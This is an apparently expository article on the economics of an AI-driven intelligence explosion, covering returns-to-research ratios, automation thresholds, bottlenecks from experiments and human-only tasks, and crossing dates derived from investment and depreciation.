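A threshold above 100% means that even if AI did all the research, its labour could not make up for how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI can still raise growth somewhat, as in Trammell and Korinek's example, where r is one third.

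The published baseline has an r of exactly 1, so its threshold is below 100% only because b is above zero. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* estimates b from how AI models' benchmark scores vary with the computing power used to train them. It finds a b of 0.064 for 131 models released since 2020 and 0.159 for 56 recent large ones, which would put the threshold at 94% and 86% respectively. But a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and nobody knows how a higher score translates into research done per chip. Whether the baseline allows an explosion therefore depends on an estimate made from a weak proxy.

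Combining this threshold with the same model's stock threshold, M*, is also a problem, because the proof assumes that AI capital already works at full efficiency, which is true only above M*. Below M*, efficiency also rises in proportion to the stock, so AI research labour grows at (2 + b)g and the share threshold is only 48%. The calibration puts AI's share at 41% today and 77% in 2050, decades before the stock reaches M*. If AI capital keeps pace with knowledge, the model economy would pass the 48% share threshold before reaching M*, where the threshold would rise to 93%.

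### Jones's automation condition

Charles Jones reached a similar condition by counting research tasks. Almeida and colleagues give his formula as

g = n/(β − α)

where β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find (1 − φ in the notation used here) and α is the share of research tasks that machines do. Suppose machines do α of the tasks and people the rest, and research output is the product M^α × H^(1 − α). If machines per researcher increase in step with knowledge, this product grows like A^α × H. Automation therefore adds α to the exponent on knowledge and offsets part of the drag from β.

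With β = 0.66 and a population that grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1.5% a year without automation, 6.25% when machines do half the tasks and 17% when they do 60%. Growth becomes infinite when machines do 66% of the tasks. With β = 3, the estimate for the US economy, automating every task raises growth only from 0.33% to 0.5%.

If λ = 1 and b = 0, the share threshold ψ* is also 1 − φ, but α and ψ measure different things. A company might use AI for half its research tasks and run a million AI workers on them, so AI supplies nearly all the effort while α is only 50%. Jones's α changes when machines learn to do new tasks, whereas ψ also rises when a company buys more chips.

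### Full automation on fixed hardware

Both conditions so far let the amount of hardware grow with the economy. Much of the AI literature addresses the narrower question of whether better software alone could keep speeding up research. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, the condition is r above 1, as given earlier. Ord regards this model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

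The growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1), so computing power C multiplies the growth rate but does not change the exponent on A, which determines whether growth accelerates. If λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, then r = 0.625, and a company that quadruples its hardware immediately doubles the flow of new ideas. But each doubling of software efficiency then lowers the growth rate by 19%, and by the time efficiency has risen tenfold, growth has returned to its rate before the purchase. If the company instead adds hardware at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows 1.67 times as fast as hardware. Progress could then be very rapid, but only for as long as spending kept growing.

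With φ = 0.6, r is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7%, whatever the size of the cluster. More hardware makes the acceleration happen sooner but does not cause it. To change r, researchers would have to find a field where ideas run out more slowly, or get better at working in parallel. If r is below 1, even full automation does not produce an intelligence explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

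### Estimates of the returns ratio

The long-run formula g = λn/(1 − φ) suggests a way to estimate r from historical data. Dividing the growth rate of knowledge, g, by the growth rate of research effort, n, gives λ/(1 − φ), which is r. For example, if research effort doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r is about 2. Estimating this ratio doesn't require knowing how to measure the stock of ideas, but estimating λ and φ separately does.

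Ege Erdil and colleagues applied this idea to several kinds of software in 2024. Their best data came from computer chess, where they estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so values slightly above 1 remain possible. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but not statistically significantly. Eth and Davidson (2025) then made r the central quantity in the debate about a software-driven explosion, assuming that AI already does all the research.

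*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops that premise. In its model, AI never does every research task, but the share that only people can do keeps shrinking. An explosion depends on how fast that share shrinks, so no particular level of automation marks its start. For an explosion to occur, the returns ratio for efficiency (r as defined above) must exceed 1. So must a second ratio, for capability, which measures how quickly AI removes the human bottleneck.

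The efficiency ratio comes from published estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The capability ratio comes from the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every four to seven months in tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

| Ratio | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
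| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that draw each input at random from its plausible range. The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Existing estimates of the pace of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and this input affects the result more than all the others combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

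The 49% comes from a model that counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out what they need for experiments and for training new models, so it is not the probability of an explosion. AI companies' spending on experiments has grown along with their workforce. If some of the past gains in efficiency came from larger experiments, dividing those gains by the growth of research labour overestimates r for a world in which hardware stops growing.

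### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive even if software research cannot sustain its own progress. This happens if the links between research sectors, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Two sectors are enough to show why this matters. Suppose AI does all the research on software and a share a of the research on chips, and that AI research labour is proportional to the quality of both. If r_s and r_c are the returns ratios for software and chips, and research tasks combine as in Jones's formula, progress accelerates when

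r_s + a × r_c > 1

With r_s = 0.9, software research on its own would slow down. The estimate for transistor density implies an r_c of about 5, so automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.15. A small amount of automation in a field with high returns can therefore make progress in the whole system self-sustaining.

The example assumes that better chip designs quickly become better chips in data centres, when this takes years of engineering and construction. It still helps explain a result from Davidson and colleagues. In what they describe as a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. If there are bottlenecks, the result holds only if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough.

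The economic part of the feedback has a similarly compact condition. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy that spends fixed shares of its output on research and on expanding production. They find explosive growth whenever

r + d > 1

where d is the percentage rise in output from a 1% increase in every input that the economy can accumulate. A 1% increase in output pays for 1% more research, which eventually adds r% to productivity, and for 1% more of the accumulable inputs, which adds d%. If r and d sum to more than 1, each round of growth pays for a larger one.

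They use an r of 0.32, which comes from US data and would rule out an explosion driven by research alone. In an ordinary economy d is roughly capital's share of income, about one third, so r + d is 0.65. AI that replaces workers allows labour to be accumulated as capital is. If AI does half of the work in producing goods, d rises to about 0.67 and the sum to 0.99. At 52% the sum reaches 1, the threshold for an explosion. AI's share of ordinary work is what matters here, given that the economy can also buy as much research labour as it can afford.

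Growth can therefore still accelerate in the long run if r is below 1. But an r below 1 rules out the fastest scenario, in which software improves itself within months on existing chips, before factories or the rest of the economy can respond.

### Measuring the feedback inside AI companies

Estimates of r from past decades assume that the relationship between effort and progress stays the same when AI takes over. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback more directly. In their model, acceleration in algorithmic efficiency sustains itself if the sum of two effects exceeds 1. The first is the direct effect of existing efficiency on further discovery, φ. The second is the core feedback loop, which is how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities, multiplied by how much a 1% gain in capabilities raises the flow of algorithmic improvements.

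For example, suppose φ is 0.4. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%, the core loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding φ gives a total of 0.8, so progress slows. If AI systems become more useful in research and the 0.5% rises to 0.8%, the total becomes 1.04. In the simple model of interchangeable AI researchers, the core loop equals λ and the condition is once again r above 1.

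To apply this to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

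They call the calculation rough, and the 9% could be too high or too low. It may be too high because engineers who finish their own tasks faster do not necessarily make discoveries faster, as they may just wait longer for experiments to run. It may be too low because the return was rising over the period it describes, so the latest value may be higher. Passing 15% would not settle the long-run outcome either, since the strength of each step can fall again as people, data or computing power become scarce. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI workers.

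Faster engineering may not help much, partly because experiments use scarce computing power. AI could ease this constraint by choosing better experiments, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight unpublished research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each run, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system always wrote the code, to separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions, with 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip for each attempt.

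Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model did so at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the results carry over to real laboratories, better research taste has the same effect as more chips for experiments, and it improves without new data centres.

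Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The probability of a runaway driven by taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence became about a year and a half earlier, in late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and their data give another reason for caution. The multiplier measures only how quickly a model matches a given result. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The test problems also have quick, automatic feedback, which many real research questions lack.

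A trend over time cannot show by itself whether the feedback is self-sustaining, because companies were also spending more on research over the same months. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this distinction the basis of a model that borrows its central idea from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Similarly, an improvement in AI grows from one development cycle to the next if its reproduction number exceeds 1:

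reproduction number = χa/h

Here a is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in capability could bring, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and h is the rate at which further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes σ for h.)

Suppose one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 30% but would also make further progress 20% harder. If 60% of the productivity gain gets through, the reproduction number is 0.9 and the improvement fades out. If the company streamlines its review process so that 80% gets through, the number rises to 1.2. The AI model is the same in both cases, so the transition to self-sustaining progress need not occur at a particular level of capability. It also need not involve removing people, as long as they pass on the gains efficiently.

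As with r, buying more computing power speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because it strengthens the feedback and the growing difficulty in equal proportion. Progress can therefore be rapid below the threshold, and the acceleration just above it may be too slow to notice. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 20% every six months, however much a company spends.

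Burtsev also finds that a group of companies can cross the threshold even if none of them would alone. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, their combined number is 1.1. A measurement from a single company, such as the estimate of 9% per index point, could therefore understate the feedback across the industry. The acceleration can also end in this model. If a line of research has a finite stock of discoveries, h rises without limit as they run out, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts.

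### Why some economists expect no explosion

Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion would require "very specific and perhaps unlikely" parameter values. Their main model has two fields, general knowledge and AI algorithms, and progress in each makes researchers in the other more productive. They set research returns at 0.8 in both fields. They set 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for algorithms, based on estimates for the US economy and the semiconductor industry.

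With these values, a 1% increase in AI knowledge eventually raises general knowledge by 0.8/3.1 = 0.26%. That raises AI knowledge by 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as much, or 0.52%. This is only about half the original gain, so the feedback dies out. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general knowledge eventually grows by 1.6% a year and AI knowledge by 5.2%. When Almeida and colleagues apply projections of US population growth, AI knowledge grows explosively for about ten years and then slows.

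The simulations that explode give at least one field a φ above 1, so that past discoveries make further progress easier without limit. The model's own equations require much less than that. The feedback becomes self-sustaining if the rate for algorithms falls from 0.4 to about 0.2, even though ideas would still get harder to find. The results for a shrinking population are also too pessimistic. They include knowledge declining by 1.6% a year, but knowledge can never decline under the model's equations, so its growth should only fall towards zero.

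A more important difference from the work on AI companies is that AI in this model never does AI research. Algorithms help people make discoveries in other fields, and those discoveries help people write better algorithms. If AI also contributed directly to AI research and every other value stayed the same, the returns ratio for algorithms would be 0.8/0.4 = 2, and progress would accelerate with a constant number of human researchers. In January 2024, Almeida and colleagues regarded AI that could replace all human labour as science fiction. Anthropic now reports that AI does about a quarter of its research and development with only broad human oversight, so leaving out the direct link is hard to defend.

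Their doubts depend only partly on that omission. In a second set of simulations, they take research returns (λ) of 0.1 from other studies, with ideas in AI getting harder to find at a rate of 0.14. The returns ratio is then 0.71, too low for an explosion on fixed hardware even if AI does all the AI research. When λ is 0.1, ten times as many researchers produce only 26% more ideas, compared with 5.6 times as many ideas when λ is 0.75. It is hard to tell from studies of people which value is more accurate for AI workers, because copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, or may coordinate much better.

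## What if some research inputs cannot be replaced by more AI?

The share threshold comes from a formula that treats research effort as a sum, so enough AI workers can make up for a shortage of anything else. But research also depends on experiments and, at least for now, on tasks that only people can do. If one of these inputs stays scarce, it can cap research effort, and no amount of AI capital will reach a critical mass above that cap.

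### How a scarce input creates a ceiling

Economists usually combine inputs of this kind with a constant-elasticity formula:

R = [w × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here L is human and AI research labour (H + qM), E is the other input, such as computing power for experiments, and w is the weight of that input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of experiments to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to experiments. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

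With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula reduces to

R = 2/(1/E + 1/L)

Suppose both inputs start at 1, so research effort is also 1. If research labour grows a hundredfold while E stays fixed, effort rises only to 1.98. Another hundredfold increase raises it only to 1.9998, because effort cannot exceed 2. With research returns (λ) of 0.75, more research labour alone can never raise the flow of ideas by more than 68%.

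The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Effort after one input grows a hundredfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |

Every σ below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.9 it is so high that it hardly matters in practice.

A ceiling changes how much AI capital a critical mass requires. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 human researchers and no AI capital, and each unit of AI capital would do the work of two people. The next table shows how many units the laboratory needs to multiply its initial research effort by a given amount, with experiments fixed.

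| Target for research effort | Units needed with perfect substitutes | Units needed with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.9 times | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| 1.99 times | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 2.1 times | 11,000 | no amount is enough |

Complementary inputs also weaken the feedback that could make progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of research spending. If AI supplies all the research labour and the amount of experimental computing power is fixed, progress therefore accelerates only while labour's share is above 1/r, where r is the returns ratio. In the example with σ = 0.5, labour's share starts at 50% and falls to 1% once labour has grown a hundredfold. With r = 2.5, the share must be above 40%, so the acceleration ends when research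 labour has grown by half. With r = 1.5, it must be above 67%, so the acceleration never starts. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, labour's share would rise instead, so progress would keep accelerating with r = 2.5 and would start to accelerate with r = 1.5 once research labour had doubled.

### Experimental computing power

AI companies test ideas by training models, which requires the same scarce chips as the rest of their work. Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI researchers from speeding up their own progress on fixed hardware.

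In their model, the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, as with perfect substitutes. If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − w)λ must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI. For example, with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and w = 0.4, the three values are 1.25, 0.95 and 0.5, so an explosion occurs only if σ is above 1.

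To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu compared the computing power companies used per employee with wages relative to the price of computing power. They had 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from chip rental rates. They had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

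The first specification measures experiments by the raw computing power they use and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). The second counts the experiments a company could run at the scale of its latest models and gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

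A made-up case shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company uses 380 times as much of it per employee. That implies a σ of 2.58. But suppose the latest models also take 1,000 times as much computing power to train. A full-scale experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only 0.38 times as many per employee, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

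Neither estimate is strong. The second depends heavily on the assumption that research computing power is a constant fraction of training computing power. Under that assumption, a regression that controls for training computing power also accounts for every change in research computing power, so relative prices can explain only changes in headcount. The first estimate depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. With an alternative calculation, it falls to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their own model an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless φ exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

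Better algorithms could also reduce the computation that experiments need. If an advance halves the computation needed for both AI workers and experiments, the same hardware can run twice as many of each. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again r above 1. This holds only if experiments of a given size remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the latest models, and companies use each advance to train more powerful models, experiments become more demanding as fast as algorithms improve.

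AI companies could settle much of this question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power for experiments. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Tasks that only people can do

Even with unlimited experiments, research would slow down if some steps still needed people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much a laboratory with a fixed budget could gain from better machines. In the main example, σ is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending. If those machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Progress would be 1.5 times as fast because the machine tasks would no longer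 constrain it, and spending the freed third of the budget on the remaining tasks would multiply that by another 1.5.

To make research progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks that people do now, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it took over 80%, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. Estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median near 0.5, give some support to the choice of σ. But they come from differences between human researchers, and AI may combine with people differently.

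*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same logic to the whole economy. Production needs many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do, and a company automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper. The tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so those that improve slowly are "weak links" that limit total output. If AI did a third of the economy's work, by value, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 20%. With σ = 0.75, it would more than triple.

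They first use the model to explain past growth. Productivity in US private business grew by about 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, after allowing for increases in capital and labour. They calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. Machines accounted for about 35% of income, so their faster improvement contributed about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total productivity growth. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, productivity growth would have been 87% lower.

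The 87% depends on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far companies had automated them in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Setting σ to 0.1 also lowers the 87% to 57%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

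In the model's projections, new ideas improve machines, which leads companies to automate more tasks. Automation raises output and therefore research spending. One version continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like past automation | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Annual advantage of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
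| Strength of feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income in the model | not this century | about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the computer version, the feedback is twice as strong as an explosion requires, but the explosion still takes about 40 years because companies must first automate the last weak links. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to the date here. In the version based on past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and the results look the same for 75 years whether or not companies eventually automate every task. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, infinite productivity on all the others would raise output only about 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve.

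These dates come from the paper's March 2026 version, and the paper warns that its numbers may change. By July, the fastest scenario had 13% growth in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor argues for at least 30% because he or she expects automation to happen sooner.

Coey (2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*) accepts the model as an account of past growth but objects to applying it to AI. The calibration extends patterns from earlier decades, while the evidence that AI is different comes mostly from the last few years. For instance, AI may help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, or choose better research directions, which would raise λ. The model also assumes a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas companies have strong reasons to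 direct research at the tasks that hold them back.

Coey's most important suggestion is to add a separate stock of digital workers, like the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Slow-growing human labour is the main drag on growth in the original model, and digital workers would reduce that drag directly. Coey concedes that criticising a model is easier than replacing it, and does not build this version.

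In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at a task once they are good enough at it, so adding digital workers would matter mainly by bringing that moment forward. The computer version of the model tries to represent a break with the past, but its pace still comes from an industry that people ran. The disagreement is about how quickly AI will learn the last tasks. However, digital workers cannot rewire a house or care for a confused patient at night, and Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of such weak links.

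### The slower of two rates

Fewer tasks are physical in AI research, so AI may remove the human bottleneck much faster there. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this with two quantities. Effective compute is the amount of research labour that a company's chips can supply, measured in human-researcher equivalents. It rises as AI becomes more efficient. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

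If people must do a share u of the tasks, research effort cannot exceed

H/u^(1/(1 − σ))

where H is the number of human researchers. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 researchers, the ceiling is 100,000 when people must do 10% of the tasks, and 10 million when they must do 1%. Research effort also cannot exceed the total supply of labour, human and AI. The paper's formula gives these results:

| Effective compute | Research effort if AI can do 90% of tasks | Research effort if AI can do 99% of tasks |
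|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90,000 | 53,000 | 91,000 |
| 900,000 | 92,000 | 841,000 |

In the top row, extra capability adds nothing because there are too few AI workers to use it. In the bottom row, it raises research effort ninefold. At 90% capability, the first tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies research effort by 5.3 and the second by only 1.7, because by then people are the bottleneck.

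In the long run, research effort grows either at the growth rate of effective compute or at the rate at which the human-only share shrinks divided by 1 − σ, whichever is slower. Suppose σ = 0.5, effective compute grows at 50% a year and the human-only share shrinks at 20% a year. The second rate is then 20%/0.5 = 40%, so research effort eventually grows at 40% a year, and faster growth in effective compute would not raise that rate. If the human-only share shrank at 30% a year, the second rate would be 60%, and research effort would eventually grow at 50% a year, the same rate as effective compute. Progress accelerates only if research effort grows fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

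The paper estimates how quickly the human-only share shrinks by assuming that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. It infers from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of that length removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At the pace of doubling since 2023, the share shrinks by about 92% a year, or 69% from software improvements alone.

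Jones and Tonetti's corresponding figures are 1.7% a year for private business and 4.2% for the computer industry. These figures cover whole industries rather than AI research, but the large gap between them and the faster estimates explains much of why one model allows an explosion within years and the other takes decades. Anthropic's figures for its own research offer a rough check. The part that AI does not do on its own shrank by a quarter in five months. At that pace it would halve in a year, which is much closer to the faster estimates. The last tasks could still prove harder than the first, and a METR test has a clear definition of success that much research lacks.

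The model leaves out experiments. If they also complement research labour, their growth rate is a third one to compare, and the slowest of the three determines the long-run pace.

### A temporary acceleration

Growth can be very fast for a time even if long-run growth has a ceiling. Suppose AI learns to do 80% of tasks and people move to the remaining 20%. With σ = 0.5, the formula for the human bottleneck then allows output to rise up to 25-fold, even if the number of people stays the same. A 25-fold rise works out to about 26% growth a year if automation takes 14 years, but only 3.3% a year if it takes a century.

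*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* simulates the growth of world output when AI can never automate some tasks, for example because of regulation or because customers prefer people. The post uses a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which AI automates more tasks as training runs become larger, and caps the share of tasks that AI can automate.

| Maximum share of tasks AI can automate | Peak annual growth | Period of growth above 10% |
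|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037, without end |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

The simulations overstate how quickly organisations change, because they assume that companies start using AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. Still, they show how crossing a threshold can matter without a permanent explosion. With a limit of 80%, the simulated economy grows by more than 10% a year for 14 years.

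Research on AI could accelerate temporarily in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the part AI can improve uses 90% of the computing power, AI can make the whole process at most ten times as efficient. Progress may accelerate at first, but it slows as the other part comes to use most of the computing power. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient by using more of it.

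The hardest tasks delay full automation much more than they delay the start of rapid growth. In a second set of simulations, *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* assumes that AI can eventually automate every task, but that up to half of all tasks require as much as a billion times more computing power for training. Growth passes 10% between 2035 and 2038 in every case, and full automation follows five to 41 years later.

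## How is the crossing date worked out from investment and depreciation?

The crossing date for a stock threshold depends on today's stock, M0, the threshold, M*, and how much investment exceeds depreciation in the meantime. The simplest calculations assume that better AI workers attract no extra investment. If investment is constant, the stock may never reach the threshold. If investment grows steadily, the stock always reaches it eventually, and in some cases the crossing date does not depend on the depreciation rate.

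*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* starts from 0.5 million units of AI capital and sets the threshold at 3 million, six times as much. The examples that follow use these two numbers, in millions of units, but assume simpler investment paths.

A quantity that grows at a constant rate g is e^(gt) times as large after t years, where e is about 2.718, and one that shrinks at a constant rate δ is e^(−δt) times as large. The natural logarithm, ln, is the inverse of the exponential, so a sixfold rise at 10% a year takes (ln 6)/0.10 = 1.79/0.10 = 17.9 years.

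### Constant investment

With constant investment the stock approaches a ceiling of I/δ, as in the case of the company that buys 100 servers a year. Call the distance still to go the gap, G = I/δ − M. The law of motion, dM/dt = I − δM, is the same as

dM/dt = δ × (I/δ − M) = δG

Each increase in the stock reduces the gap by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by δG a year, a constant proportional rate of δ. The crossing date then follows in four steps.

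1. The gap starts at I/δ − M0, so after t years it is (I/δ − M0) × e^(−δt).
2. When the stock reaches the threshold, the gap is I/δ − M*.
3. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives e^(δt*) = (I/δ − M0)/(I/δ − M*).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

t* = (1/δ) × ln[(I/δ − M0)/(I/δ − M*)]

The formula works only if the ceiling is above the threshold, which means that I must exceed δM*, the investment that would just replace a year's losses at the threshold. A company that spends less will never cross the threshold.

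The table shows the formula's results for a constant investment of 0.0931 million units a year, which gives a crossing after 46 years when depreciation is 2%.

| Depreciation rate | Ceiling, I/δ | Minimum investment, δM* | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0 | 26.9 years |
| 1% | 9.31 | 0.03 | 33.4 years |
| 2% | 4.66 | 0.06 | 46.0 years |
| 3% | 3.10 | 0.09 | 107.6 years |
| 4% | 2.33 | 0.12 | never |

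Raising depreciation from 2% to 3% delays the crossing by about 60 years because it lowers the ceiling almost to the threshold. The gap between the stock and its ceiling has to shrink from 4.16 to 1.66 at 2%, but from 2.60 to 0.10 at 3%. In the 3% case, the stock's growth slows from 0.078 a year at the start to 0.003 a year just before the crossing. At 3.1% the crossing takes 215 years, and above 3.103% it never happens.

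A depreciation rate δ is easier to judge as an average lifetime, 1/δ. A textbook published by Macmillan gives the example of capital that lasts 25 years on average and so depreciates at 4% a year. A rate of 2% means an average life of 50 years, and a rate of 20% means five. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), which models a population of machines that build more machines, measures time in these lifetimes. Whether the population grows or shrinks then depends only on the ratio of production to retirement.

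The same change of units simplifies the constant-investment formula. Let k be investment as a multiple of the minimum, I/(δM*), and let x be the fraction of the threshold that already exists, M0/M*. Then

t*, in average lifetimes = ln[(k − x)/(k − 1)]

Here x is one sixth. The crossing comes after 0.6 lifetimes if investment is twice the minimum, and after 2.2 lifetimes if it is 10% above the minimum. For capital that lasts 50 years, those are 30 and 112 years. For capital that lasts five years (20% depreciation), they are 3 and 11 years, but the minimum is ten times as high. It is then 0.6 million units a year, which is more than the starting stock.

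Someone with a deadline can turn the formula round. To cross after T years, annual investment must be

I = δ × (M* − M0 × e^(−δT))/(1 − e^(−δT))

At 2% depreciation, crossing in 23 years instead of 46 takes an investment of 0.146 a year, about 56% more.

### Adding up what survives

Investment is rarely constant, and a more general way to find the stock is to add up everything that has survived. Economists call this the perpetual inventory method. Stevens (1989), in *A Substitute for the Capital Stock Variable in Investment Functions*, writes the stock after t years as

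M(t) = M0 × (1 − δ)^t + the sum of past purchases, each multiplied by (1 − δ)^age

In the 46-year example, companies buy 4.28 million units in total. About 2.8 million of them are still in use at the crossing, along with 0.2 million of the original 0.5 million.

Stevens subtracts losses once a year, while using e^(−δt) applies them continuously. The difference is small at low rates (the crossing at 2% moves from 46.0 to 45.6 years) but matters for short-lived equipment. A continuous rate of 20% removes only 18.1% of a stock in a year, because the stock shrinks as the losses occur. If a company loses a fifth of its machines in a year, the continuous rate is −ln(0.8) = 22.3%.

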